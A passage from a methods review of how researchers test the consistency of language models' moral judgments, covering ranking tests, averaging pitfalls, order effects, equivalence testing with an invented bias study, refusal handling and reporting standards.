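- **A mixture of rankings** (the general random utility model). The model draws a ranking at random for each choice, so P(x, y) is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y.

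The mixture test allows for a model that has several moral outlooks. Suppose a model follows each of these rankings a third of the time: care > fairness > loyalty, fairness > loyalty > care, and loyalty > care > fairness. It then picks care over fairness, fairness over loyalty, and loyalty over care, each with probability 2/3. Its majority choices form a cycle, even though each individual choice follows a ranking, so it fails the test for a single ranking but passes the mixture test. Groups of people can produce the same pattern, which is one reason Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, warn against using pooled human judgments as the standard for a model.

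With three options, the mixture test requires that

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

for every way of assigning the options to x, y and z. With seven, this condition is no longer enough, so Wasson and colleagues used a program to look for weights on all 5,040 possible rankings that would reproduce the 21 probabilities.

A very confident model can fail the mixture test because of a small deviation. If x always beats y and y always beats z, every ranking in the mixture puts x above z, so P(x, z) must be exactly 1. A value of 0.95 fails because 1 + 1 − 0.95 = 1.05, which exceeds the limit of 1. In the fourth block, GPT-5.2 followed the same ranking with at least 90% certainty in both orders, yet passed the mixture test in only one order. The paper does not report what numerical tolerance the program used, so it is unclear how serious such failures are.

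### What the five models did

| Model | One ranking, at least 50% | One ranking, at least 90% | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

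Wasson and colleagues describe this structure as partial and unstable, but it is far more than chance would produce. If a model chose at random in each of the 21 pairs, its choices would form a single ranking only 0.24% of the time, compared with the 60% observed. The failures were also often small. In 15 of the 24 sets that had no single ranking, only one of the 35 possible groups of three principles formed a cycle.

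One of those cycles appeared in both GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek. It involved a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, a staff member interrupting a mayor's speech, and a former general saying that he would never buy an American product. Both models produced the cycle in both orders, so position can't easily explain it. Each pairing may have drawn attention to a different feature of the acts, as can happen when people compare things side by side.

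Reversing the order of the two situations changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 cases (six blocks for each of five models). This count includes even the smallest changes, such as sanctity and authority trading adjacent places in GPT-5.2's first block. But in one block each for Llama 4, Gemini and Grok, 20 of the 21 choices flipped. Grok at first ranked a man who stops his wife from leaving home at the top and an ambassador who jokes about the stupidity of Americans at the bottom. After the order was reversed, they had traded places.

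The obvious explanation, a pull toward one position, doesn't fit all the results. In the fifth block, Llama 4 at first judged the fairness violation worse than the emotional-care violation, Gemini judged the opposite, and both reversed their judgments after the swap. If both models received the same prompts, they stuck to opposite positions on that pair but to the same position on physical care against loyalty, so at least one of them had no uniform pull. An error in matching the digits to the situations after the swap could also reverse a ranking. Wasson and colleagues have published the probabilities, so other researchers can look for the cause.

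A model can pass the tests without weighing moral values. For example, a model that always picked the longer sentence would have a perfectly transitive ranking. Wasson and colleagues therefore treat transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for weighing moral values.

### How averaging can produce a ranking

Researchers often pool a model's answers before they describe its values. To see how this affects the results, Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 probabilities for each pair of principles and repeated the tests. Llama 4 still failed, but the other four models now each had a single ranking and passed the mixture test. None reached the 90% standard. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last.

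For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched the ranking from none of the 12 individual sets. The paper reports the same for GPT-5.2, but its results list the averaged ranking for GPT-5.2's fourth block, in both orders. DeepSeek and Grok each had one set whose ranking differed from the average only in the order of two adjacent items. The most striking case is Gemini, which passed the mixture test on average but in none of its individual sets.

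An invented example with three values shows how this can happen:

| | Care worse than fairness | Fairness worse than loyalty | Care worse than loyalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Cycle |
| Reversed order | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 | Cycle in the other direction |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Care, fairness, loyalty |

The average of the two orders gives a ranking and passes the mixture test, though each order alone does neither. Averaging conflicting answers moves the probabilities toward 0.5, which makes the test easier to pass. With three options, any probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3 pass, because the left side of the condition can't exceed 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

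Averaging can therefore help a model pass the mixture test, but it can't make the model fail if every set passes, because an average of mixtures of rankings is also a mixture of rankings. On the test for a single ranking, averaging can turn failures into a pass or passes into a failure. For example, each of the three equally likely rankings in the earlier example passes, but their average fails because it contains a cycle.

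Physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings from individual sets, so its place at the top of the averaged ranking reflects a real tendency in these choices. Wasson and colleagues conclude that averaging created an illusory structure, which is too strong as a general reading of the averages. The average supports the claim that a model usually picks the physical-care violation as worse across these vignettes, but not that the model applies the averaged ranking to each new case.

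### When averaging over orders is a correction

Suppose a model picks the care violation over the loyalty violation with probability 0.95 when the care violation comes first and 0.65 when it comes second. The model favors care in both orders, so counterbalancing works as it does for a single pair, and the average of 0.80 is a reasonable estimate of the model's leaning.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.15. Their average is 0.55, which also appears to favor care, but the model's choice depends on which act comes first. Ranking this pair as "care above loyalty" would hide the main finding. It is better to record the pair as unresolved and report both probabilities. The remaining pairs may still form a partial ranking.

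Averaging over severity blocks differs from averaging over orders because each block contains different acts. If a model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty in serious cases and the reverse in mild ones, neither result is a distortion that averaging should remove. The average describes this mixture of cases, and a different mixture could give a different ranking. Wasson and colleagues averaged over orders and blocks in one step, so their result doesn't show which kind of averaging produced the ranking. Averaging the two orders within each block and then testing the resulting 30 sets would separate the two effects.

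### Whether the ranking is about care and loyalty

The claim that models put care first and loyalty last depends on what the sentences represent, unlike the transitivity tests, which concern seven sentences at a time. Human raters had scored how wrong each act was on a five-point scale, and the acts within a block were not equally severe. In the fourth block, running over the squirrel scored 3.2 and the bake sale 1.9. The loyalty violation had the lowest score in all six blocks. A model that picked the act most people consider worse would therefore put loyalty last, regardless of how it weighed loyalty as a value.

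Comparing acts with similar scores from different blocks would help. The ambassador's joke, a loyalty violation from the most severe block, scored 2.8. A teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler, a physical-care violation from the mildest block, scored 2.7. But matching scores doesn't fully separate severity from value, because people who care little about loyalty will rate disloyal acts as mild. A model's choice between two equally rated acts shows how its priorities differ from the raters' priorities.

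The principle labels also came from people, and Wasson and colleagues did not check whether the models would assign the same ones. Five of the six physical-care violations involve harm to animals (cats, cows, a squirrel and a pony), so "physical care comes first" may mainly mean that these models judge cruelty to animals harshly. Even this interpretation applies only to choices made with one wording and without reasoning before the answer. Reasoning could make the choices more or less orderly.

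### Consistency under one ethical theory

A model might have no fixed ranking because ethical theories disagree about what matters. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) therefore tried to hold the theory constant in *Incoherent by Design?*. They used deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules), utilitarianism (which judges acts by their outcomes) and virtue ethics (which considers the character of the person acting).

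The researchers wrote four scenarios, including one about lying to a dying mother with dementia who keeps asking for her late husband. For each theory, they framed each scenario in three ways and gave the prompts to three small open models, which produced 108 responses. Software agents and human annotators translated the responses into modal logic, a formal language that can express what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The researchers then checked each pair of responses to the same scenario under the same theory for contradictions.

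The study reports contradiction rates of up to 78%, a figure from the deontological version of the dementia scenario, where 7 of the 9 pairs conflicted. Across all four scenarios, the paper's tables show conflicts in 9 of 36 pairs for deontology, 7 of 36 for utilitarianism and 3 of 36 for virtue ethics, or 18% overall. The paper's stated averages for utilitarianism and virtue ethics, 22% and 14%, are higher than these counts imply.

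The framings were also not equivalent. Under one, lying to the mother violates a universal duty to tell the truth, and under another, telling her the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. The question "Is this morally correct?" followed both. Both framings appeal to a duty but support opposite acts, so a model could reasonably emphasize different considerations in its replies. The prompts also didn't include an instruction to reason as a deontologist.

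In one response from the paper's example of an inconsistency, the right choice depends on motivations and consequences. In the other, it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term consequences. These responses differ in emphasis but hardly contradict each other. The study also didn't measure a noise floor for these conflicts. It is therefore weak evidence that models can't apply a theory consistently. A stricter test would state the theory's rule in every prompt and change only details that are irrelevant to the rule.

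*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tests coherence without choosing a moral theory. In one of its three scenarios, a model monitoring an industrial plant must decide whether to intervene in a chemical leak against its instructions. The leak gets worse over five levels, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. A coherent model may always intervene, never intervene, or switch once at some level, but it should not switch back. This condition, called monotonicity, adapts the idea behind transitivity to a series of single decisions.

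They also wrote five paraphrases of each level and ran each one 100 times on each of nine leading models. Paraphrasing alone shifted the rate at which a model chose the measured action by up to 99 percentage points, and no model was coherent across all three scenarios. With 100 runs, the standard error of each rate is at most 5 points, so sampling error can't explain a 99-point shift. But that is the largest shift among 135 possible cases (nine models, three scenarios and five levels), so it is weak evidence of the typical effect of a paraphrase.

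### Moral performance and moral competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that condemns the curious nurse because it answers "wrong" to every vignette containing "without permission" performs well on that vignette without being competent. The difference matters for predicting the model's other judgments, because it will also condemn a nurse who opens a file without permission to save the patient's life.

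Contrast pairs and equivalent pairs can provide evidence of competence, but that evidence is limited because a model can imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitment behind it. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. Imitation is easiest on a famous pair and would be harder across many new pairs that test the same consideration in different settings.

A model can be competent without following a single ranking. Haas and colleagues argue that a model with many kinds of users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments, and Wasson and colleagues propose their mixture test to measure this. But a model could pass the test by picking a ranking at random for each question, which would not help a user who wants advice from one consistent outlook.

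Some researchers doubt that "competence" is the right word. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the term contested when applied to language models and favors studying their outputs in moral contexts as a separate question. Researchers can state many results of paired scenarios without the word. For example, they can report that Anna's reason changes the probability of "wrong" by 0.4 when the background is fixed, and leave open whether that amounts to moral understanding.

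### Whether the vignette has already done the work

Moral competence also includes recognizing which features of a situation matter, and a vignette may leave the model little of this to do. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models and found that almost all used scenarios with the relevant features already highlighted. They compare this to doing "99% of the work" for the model and testing it on the rest.

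*Discerning What Matters* reports two experiments in which raters compared answers from six models with answers from non-experts, without having to agree on a correct verdict. With 12 published vignettes, raters judged four of the models significantly better than the non-experts at identifying the morally relevant features, and none worse. With 12 new scenarios that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant details, they judged three of the models significantly worse at this, and none better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated chance of beating the non-expert answer on this measure fell from about 53% to about 41%.

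The two experiments differed in more than the amount of clutter in their scenarios. The published vignettes may have been in the models' training data. The new ones avoided morally loaded words, and GPT-4o had rewritten them. Most of the raters lived in North America in the first experiment and in the United Kingdom in the second. Any of these differences could have contributed to the drop. The models tested are well over a year old.

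*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) gives a more favorable picture of frontier models. The rubrics they wrote for analyzing moral cases included 83% to 89% of the considerations in human-written rubrics. The models' rubrics also contained at least 2.26 times as many distinct relevant considerations. This is good evidence that the models can identify moral considerations when asked to. It doesn't show that they would do so while carrying out another task, or weigh the considerations well.

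The best reply to the objection is that researchers need controlled cases to find out why a model fails. If a model is given a long hospital record and its judgment doesn't reflect that Anna opened the file out of curiosity, it may have failed to identify her reason, or it may have identified the reason and given it no weight. A short contrast pair tests how much weight the model gives the reason, because the reason is hard to miss in a short text. The researcher can then put the same two versions of Anna's reason into otherwise identical long records. If the gap in the probability of "wrong" is 0.4 with the short vignettes and 0.1 with the records, the model can use Anna's reason when the text makes it obvious, but uses it much less when it appears among many other facts. Asking the model in a separate call why Anna opened the file would help show whether it can find the reason in the record.

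## Choosing a design and reading its result

Long records, short vignettes, separate calls and joint presentations can all give different results for the same model, because each tests something slightly different. The choice among them depends on the question. Four common questions lead to four designs:

| Question | Design | Quantity to estimate | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an irrelevant detail change verdicts? | Equivalent pairs in separate calls | Difference in the probability of "wrong" for each pair, with its average and spread | Opposite shifts that cancel in the average |
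| Does the model register a relevant detail? | Contrast pairs in separate calls, with the background stated | Difference in the probability of "wrong", or in ratings, in a direction predicted beforehand | Other facts that the model infers from the detail |
| Does the model respond as a human sample did? | The human procedure, repeated with the model | The model's difference minus the human difference | Unequal exposure to the scenarios |
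| Which of two acts does the model call worse when shown both? | Head-to-head choice in both orders | Probability of picking each act, for each order and on average | Position effect |

When testing whether an irrelevant detail affects a model's judgment, it is better to present the two scenarios in separate calls. If the model sees two nurses who differ only in name side by side, the purpose of the test is obvious. Judgments can also flip by chance, and running each scenario more times reduces the influence of those flips. Repeated runs can't reveal shifts that go in opposite directions in different pairs and cancel out in the average.

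Separate calls also suit a relevant detail, because the model has to respond to it without seeing a second case that makes it obvious. Stating the background makes the model less likely to infer facts about the ward or the patient. If the model answers "wrong" to both vignettes in 99% of calls, the difference in verdicts will be close to zero however much the detail matters, so ratings are the better measure. A few equivalent pairs with edits of the same length help show that the model is not just reacting to any change in the text.

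A comparison between a model and people has to use the same design as the human study. If people rated the two nurses 25 points apart and the model rates them 40 points apart, the result to report is the 15-point difference between those gaps. Comparing individual verdicts isn't enough, because a model can reach the same verdict as people in each case and still change its ratings by a different amount when a detail changes.

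When the question is which of two acts is worse, showing them together doesn't distort the measurement, because the comparison is what is being measured. Rating the acts separately could even give the opposite ranking. Showing the pair in both orders reveals whether the choice depends on the acts or on their positions.

### An invented study of 6,400 calls

The following study and its results are invented. A researcher wants to know whether a model judges men and women differently for the same act, and writes 40 stories in two versions each. The versions differ only in the name and pronouns of the person acting, so the nurse who opens a file out of curiosity is Anna in one and Daniel in the other. The researcher uses two option orders, four wordings of the question and ten repeats:

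40 pairs × 2 versions × 2 orders × 4 wordings × 10 repeats = 6,400 separate calls

Each version of a story therefore gets 80 calls. If the model answers "wrong" in 52 of the calls about Anna and 58 of the calls about Daniel, the difference for that pair is 58/80 − 52/80 = 0.075. Repeating this for every story reduces the 6,400 answers to 40 differences, which average 0.04. A difference is positive when the model answers "wrong" more often about the man.

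To get an interval, the researcher uses a bootstrap. A program draws 40 pairs at random from the original 40, returning each pair before the next draw, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all. It averages their differences and repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these averages run from −0.01 to 0.09. The program draws whole pairs, not single calls, because the researcher wants to generalize to new stories. The wordings stay the same, so the interval doesn't cover how the result might change with a fifth wording.

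Sauter and Schirmer calculated the intervals in their study of added context in much the same way, also with 10,000 resamples.

### Why "not significant" does not show invariance

The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. This does not show that the model treats men and women alike. The estimate is 0.04, so the data fit a true difference of 0.08 as well as they fit a difference of zero.

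A researcher could also get a nonsignificant result by testing fewer pairs. With five pairs that had the same average and varied as much as these 40, the interval would run from about −0.16 to 0.24. It would also include zero, but the study would have shown almost nothing.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, makes this point about claims that a compressed model, which needs less memory, performs as well as the original. A very large study has the opposite problem, because even an effect too small to matter will be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points this out about its own set of more than 11,000 paired trials.

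Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether the difference is small enough to ignore. They first fix a tolerance, here 0.10, and then try to reject both the claim that the true difference is 0.10 or more and the claim that it is −0.10 or less. With each test at the 5% level, this procedure, known as two one-sided tests (TOST), gives the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10.

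The standard error in the invented study is about 0.05/1.96, or 0.0255, so the 90% interval is

0.04 ± 1.645 × 0.0255, or about −0.002 to 0.082

The interval lies within the tolerance, so the researcher can report that the average difference for stories like these is smaller than 10 percentage points. This supports near-invariance on average but doesn't show that the difference is zero. With a tolerance of 0.05, the same data would have been inconclusive, which is why the researcher must choose the tolerance before seeing the results.

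An effect can be statistically significant and still lie within the tolerance. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Four models' performance differed significantly between the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, and all four passed the equivalence test.

The tolerance needs a justification from outside the data. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the differences it treats as important are 30 to 48 points, and also reports results for 3 and 7 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. A tolerance of 0.10 is generous for moral verdicts. If a hospital used the model to judge 1,000 complaints about men, a difference just under 0.10 could mean almost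 100 more verdicts of "wrong" than if the same complaints were about women.

A researcher who didn't fix a tolerance can report the smallest one the data would have passed, which is 0.082 here. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports its results this way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that such a figure only rules out larger effects and doesn't establish equivalence, and it treats the result as inconclusive when the figure is too large to defend as a tolerance.

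The number of pairs needed depends on how close the true difference is to the tolerance. If s is the standard deviation of the differences across pairs, m the tolerance and δ a nonzero true difference, an 80% chance of passing requires roughly

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × s / (m − |δ|))²

With s = 0.16 and m = 0.10, a true difference of 0.04 requires about 44 pairs, and a true difference of 0.08 requires about 400.

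### Shifts that cancel

The invented model passed the test on average, but the width of the interval suggests that its judgments of men and women differ in some stories. A standard error of 0.0255 means that the 40 differences have a standard deviation of about 0.0255 × √40, or 0.16. Chance variation between calls would produce a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/80 + 0.25/80), or 0.08. The true differences must therefore vary too, with a standard deviation of about √(0.16² − 0.08²), or 0.14.

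If the true differences follow a bell curve centered on 0.04, the model's rate of condemning the man is more than 0.10 above its rate for the woman in about a third of the stories, and more than 0.10 below it in about a sixth. The detail therefore changes the rate by more than the tolerance in about half of the stories, even though the average difference is within the tolerance.

In an extreme case, a model might be 30 percentage points more likely to condemn men than women in each of 20 stories about violence, and 30 points more likely to condemn women than men in each of 20 stories about neglected children. The average difference between the sexes would be zero, even though the person's sex changed the probability of condemnation by 30 points in every story.

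Singh found this kind of cancellation in published test results for compressed models. In 145 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. These tests used questions with correct answers rather than moral dilemmas, but changes in answers can cancel out in the same way in both.

The researcher can fix this by publishing all 40 differences and a measure of their size that ignores direction. Averaging the absolute differences would overstate their size, because chance alone could produce an average of up to about 0.06 even with no true difference. The researcher can instead calculate each pair's difference twice, once from the first five repeats and once from the last five, and multiply the two results. Chance errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel when the researcher averages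 the products over all pairs. In the invented study, the average product would be about 0.021. Its square root, about 0.145, is the typical size of a shift.

Sauter and Schirmer also report a flip rate, the share of scenarios in which the more likely choice changes. Because this rate depends on crossing 0.5 and not on the size of the shift, it includes a change in probability from 0.49 to 0.51 but not one from 0.60 to 0.95. They therefore also count the scenarios that started near 0.5.

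If the shifts seem to depend on the subject of the story, the researcher should check this on new stories, because anyone who sorts 40 differences in enough ways will eventually find a pattern.

### When a mixed-effects model helps

A mixed-effects model is a regression that estimates average effects together with how much they vary between groups, such as pairs of stories. For the invented study it could be

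logit P(wrong) = β₀ + β₁ × man + β₂ × order + w + u + v × man

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, "man" is 1 for the male version and 0 for the female one, and "order" is 1 when "wrong" comes first and 0 otherwise. The other terms mean the following:

- β₀ is the starting level, for an average story about a woman with "acceptable" printed first and the first of the four wordings.
- β₁ is the average effect of making the person a man, and β₂ is the effect of printing "wrong" first.
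- w is the effect of each other wording compared with the first. Four wordings are too few to estimate reliably how much wordings in general vary, so the model gives each one its own fixed effect.
- u is how much more or less readily a particular story draws the verdict "wrong".
- v is how far the effect of the person's sex in that story departs from the average. If v varies widely, shifts in different stories may be canceling.

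Leaving out v fixes the effect of the person's sex at the same value in every story, so the standard error for β₁ can be much too small for a claim about new stories.

For a complete, balanced study such as this one, the 40 differences are enough to answer the main question without a regression. A mixed-effects model is useful when some combinations have missing answers, when the same people judge several scenarios, or when the researcher wants to know whether the effect of the person's sex depends on the wording. Sauter and Schirmer used one for their 132 human participants, with a term for how readily each person broke rules and another for how readily each scenario led people to break them. Their formula has no term that lets the effect of context differ between scenarios, so its standard errors are a weak basis for predicting how people would respond to new scenarios.

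An analysis of separate calls to one model needs no participant term, because a call has no stable traits that carry over to other calls. In a study of conversations, a conversation term would account for answers that influence each other, and a study of personas would need a persona term. With three or four language models, it is better to estimate each model's effect separately than to treat them as a random sample of all models.

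The logit scale can mislead readers who are used to percentages. A β₁ of 0.4 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.60, but raises 0.95 only to 0.97. Anyone who sets a tolerance in percentage points therefore has to convert the result back to probabilities. These regressions can also fail when the model gives the same answer every time, while simple differences still work.

### First judgments from a conversation study

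A researcher who has run only conversations can still estimate the result of presenting the scenarios separately. Suppose half of the conversations start with the allergy check and half with curiosity. If the first message matches a separate call word for word, and the model and settings are the same, the first answers are as good as answers from separate calls. Later answers may include carryover, so they don't belong in this estimate.

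Announcing further cases in the prompt may change a model's answer to the first one. A model told "You will judge two cases about nurses" might avoid giving the first nurse the harshest rating in case the second is worse, or infer that the researcher wants to compare the two. An announcement in the system message could have the same effect. To check for this, the researcher can rerun the first message without the announcement and compare the answers.

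The method uses only the first answer from each conversation. A thousand conversations with two vignettes, half starting with each, contain 2,000 answers but only 500 first answers per vignette. If every conversation started with the allergy check, there would be no first answers about curiosity, and the researcher would have to run new conversations.

### When designs disagree

An effect can be significant in one design and nonsignificant in another without the two results disagreeing. If separate calls give a difference of 0.06 with an interval from 0.01 to 0.11, and conversations give 0.04 with an interval from −0.01 to 0.09, the estimates are only 0.02 apart. To test whether the designs disagree, the researcher subtracts one design's result from the other's for each pair, then resamples the pairs to get an interval for the average difference.

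If the designs disagree, the direction of the difference can help in choosing the next test. Suppose the model rates the curious nurse's act as worse than the allergy check by 0.15 when it sees them in separate calls and by 0.45 when it sees them together. The comparison may have drawn attention to the nurse's reason, or the model may have recognized the test. Adding a hint about the expected result to the separate calls would show how easily such recognition changes the answer.

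If the gap is instead 0.60 in separate calls and 0.35 in a joint presentation, the model may have assumed different facts about the ward in the separate calls. Stating those facts in both vignettes should then reduce the gap in separate calls. If it doesn't, the model may be using a different standard of comparison for each vignette.

For an equivalent pair, a difference of 0.20 between separate calls can disappear when both cases appear in the same call. The difference between separate calls still matters, because a user who asks only about Daniel would get a harsher verdict than one who asks only about Anna.

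Averaging the designs' results would produce a number that describes none of these situations. The result from the design closest to how people will use the model deserves the most emphasis, with the others reported beside it. A claim about the model's judgment in general needs support from several designs, and that support may be hard to get. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, only 35.7% of model-scenario combinations had the same verdict under all three protocols.

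### Refusals and unreadable answers

A model may refuse to judge, discuss the case without choosing a side, or choose a side in a form the scoring program can't read. Counting these separately matters because a refusal can look like a moral judgment once the researcher has processed it.

Suppose the model gives these answers in the 80 calls for each version of one story:

| | "Wrong" | "Acceptable" | Refused | "Wrong" as a share of verdicts |
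|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Daniel | 40 | 10 | 30 | 0.80 |

The model answered "wrong" 40 times for each person. If the researcher drops the refusals, its rate of "wrong" answers seems 0.30 higher for Daniel, because it refused in calls where it might have excused him.

The researcher can find the limits by counting all 30 refusals first as "acceptable" and then as "wrong". The first count makes Daniel's share 40/80 and the difference zero, and the second makes his share 70/80 and the difference 0.375. If a study's conclusion holds at both limits, the refusals can't overturn it. The difference in refusal rates is also a finding, because the model answered every question about Anna but refused over a third of those about Daniel.

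Filling in 0.5 for missing answers can also create a difference. If the model condemns Anna in 90% of calls and refuses every question about Daniel, the calculated difference is −0.40 even though the model never judged him. Sauter and Schirmer fill in 0.5 when a question format gives no valid answer. Refusals and invalid answers made up less than 5% of replies for most of their models, so this probably had little effect on their averages, but it could still affect the results for individual scenarios.

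In the main study, 4.3% of calls were labeled as refusals, which Huang never scored. Most of these calls concerned the two dilemmas about a vet. In a follow-up test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused these two dilemmas, while GPT-5.6-Luna never did. However, in 118 of the 121 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answers labeled as refusals, the model discussed the dilemma but refused to give a moral judgment as a number. Allowing free text would have recovered more from these answers than repeating the rating question.

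Excluding difficult cases can make a model look more stable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* leaves out 40 posts because three runs gave three different verdicts, so there was no majority to use as a reference. These are among the least stable cases, but they are only 1.4% of the posts, so excluding them must have a small effect on the average flip rate.

The rule for extracting a model's final answer can affect the score more than the choice of model does. Singh found that changing this rule raised one model's score on a mathematics test from 0.232 to 0.566, even though the model's text was the same. A researcher should therefore settle the rule on practice data and check a sample of the extracted answers by hand, without knowing which version of the story each answer came from.

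### What to publish

In Singh's audit of 16 claims that a compressed model matched its original, none stated a numerical tolerance in advance, and none came with the individual answers for the tests on which it relied. Readers had no way to check those claims for themselves. For a study of paired moral scenarios, they would need the following:

- The full prompts, including the system message and anything that software adds. Huang found that Anthropic's command-line program for Claude by default added a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering and descriptions of 30 tools.
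- The exact model version and the dates of the calls. Huang repeated some questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 after seven weeks, under the same model name. One measure of its position effect had fallen from −0.176 to −0.091, while its yes-no contrast was still −0.273. The first change rests on only 11 matched groups of questions, so its size is uncertain. Anyone who adds new calls to old data should first repeat some of the old ones.
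- The settings, including the temperature, the reasoning setting and how much reasoning actually took place.
- The orders of the options and scenarios, with the number of calls for each.
- The tolerance and when the researcher fixed it, the rule for reading answers, and the unprocessed answers themselves.
- The results for every pair, with counts of "wrong", "acceptable", refused and unreadable answers for each order and wording.

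Readers who have the results for every pair can look for shifts that cancel out and apply a stricter tolerance than the researcher did. If they think one of the 40 stories suggests something different about a man than about a woman, they can leave it out and recalculate the average.
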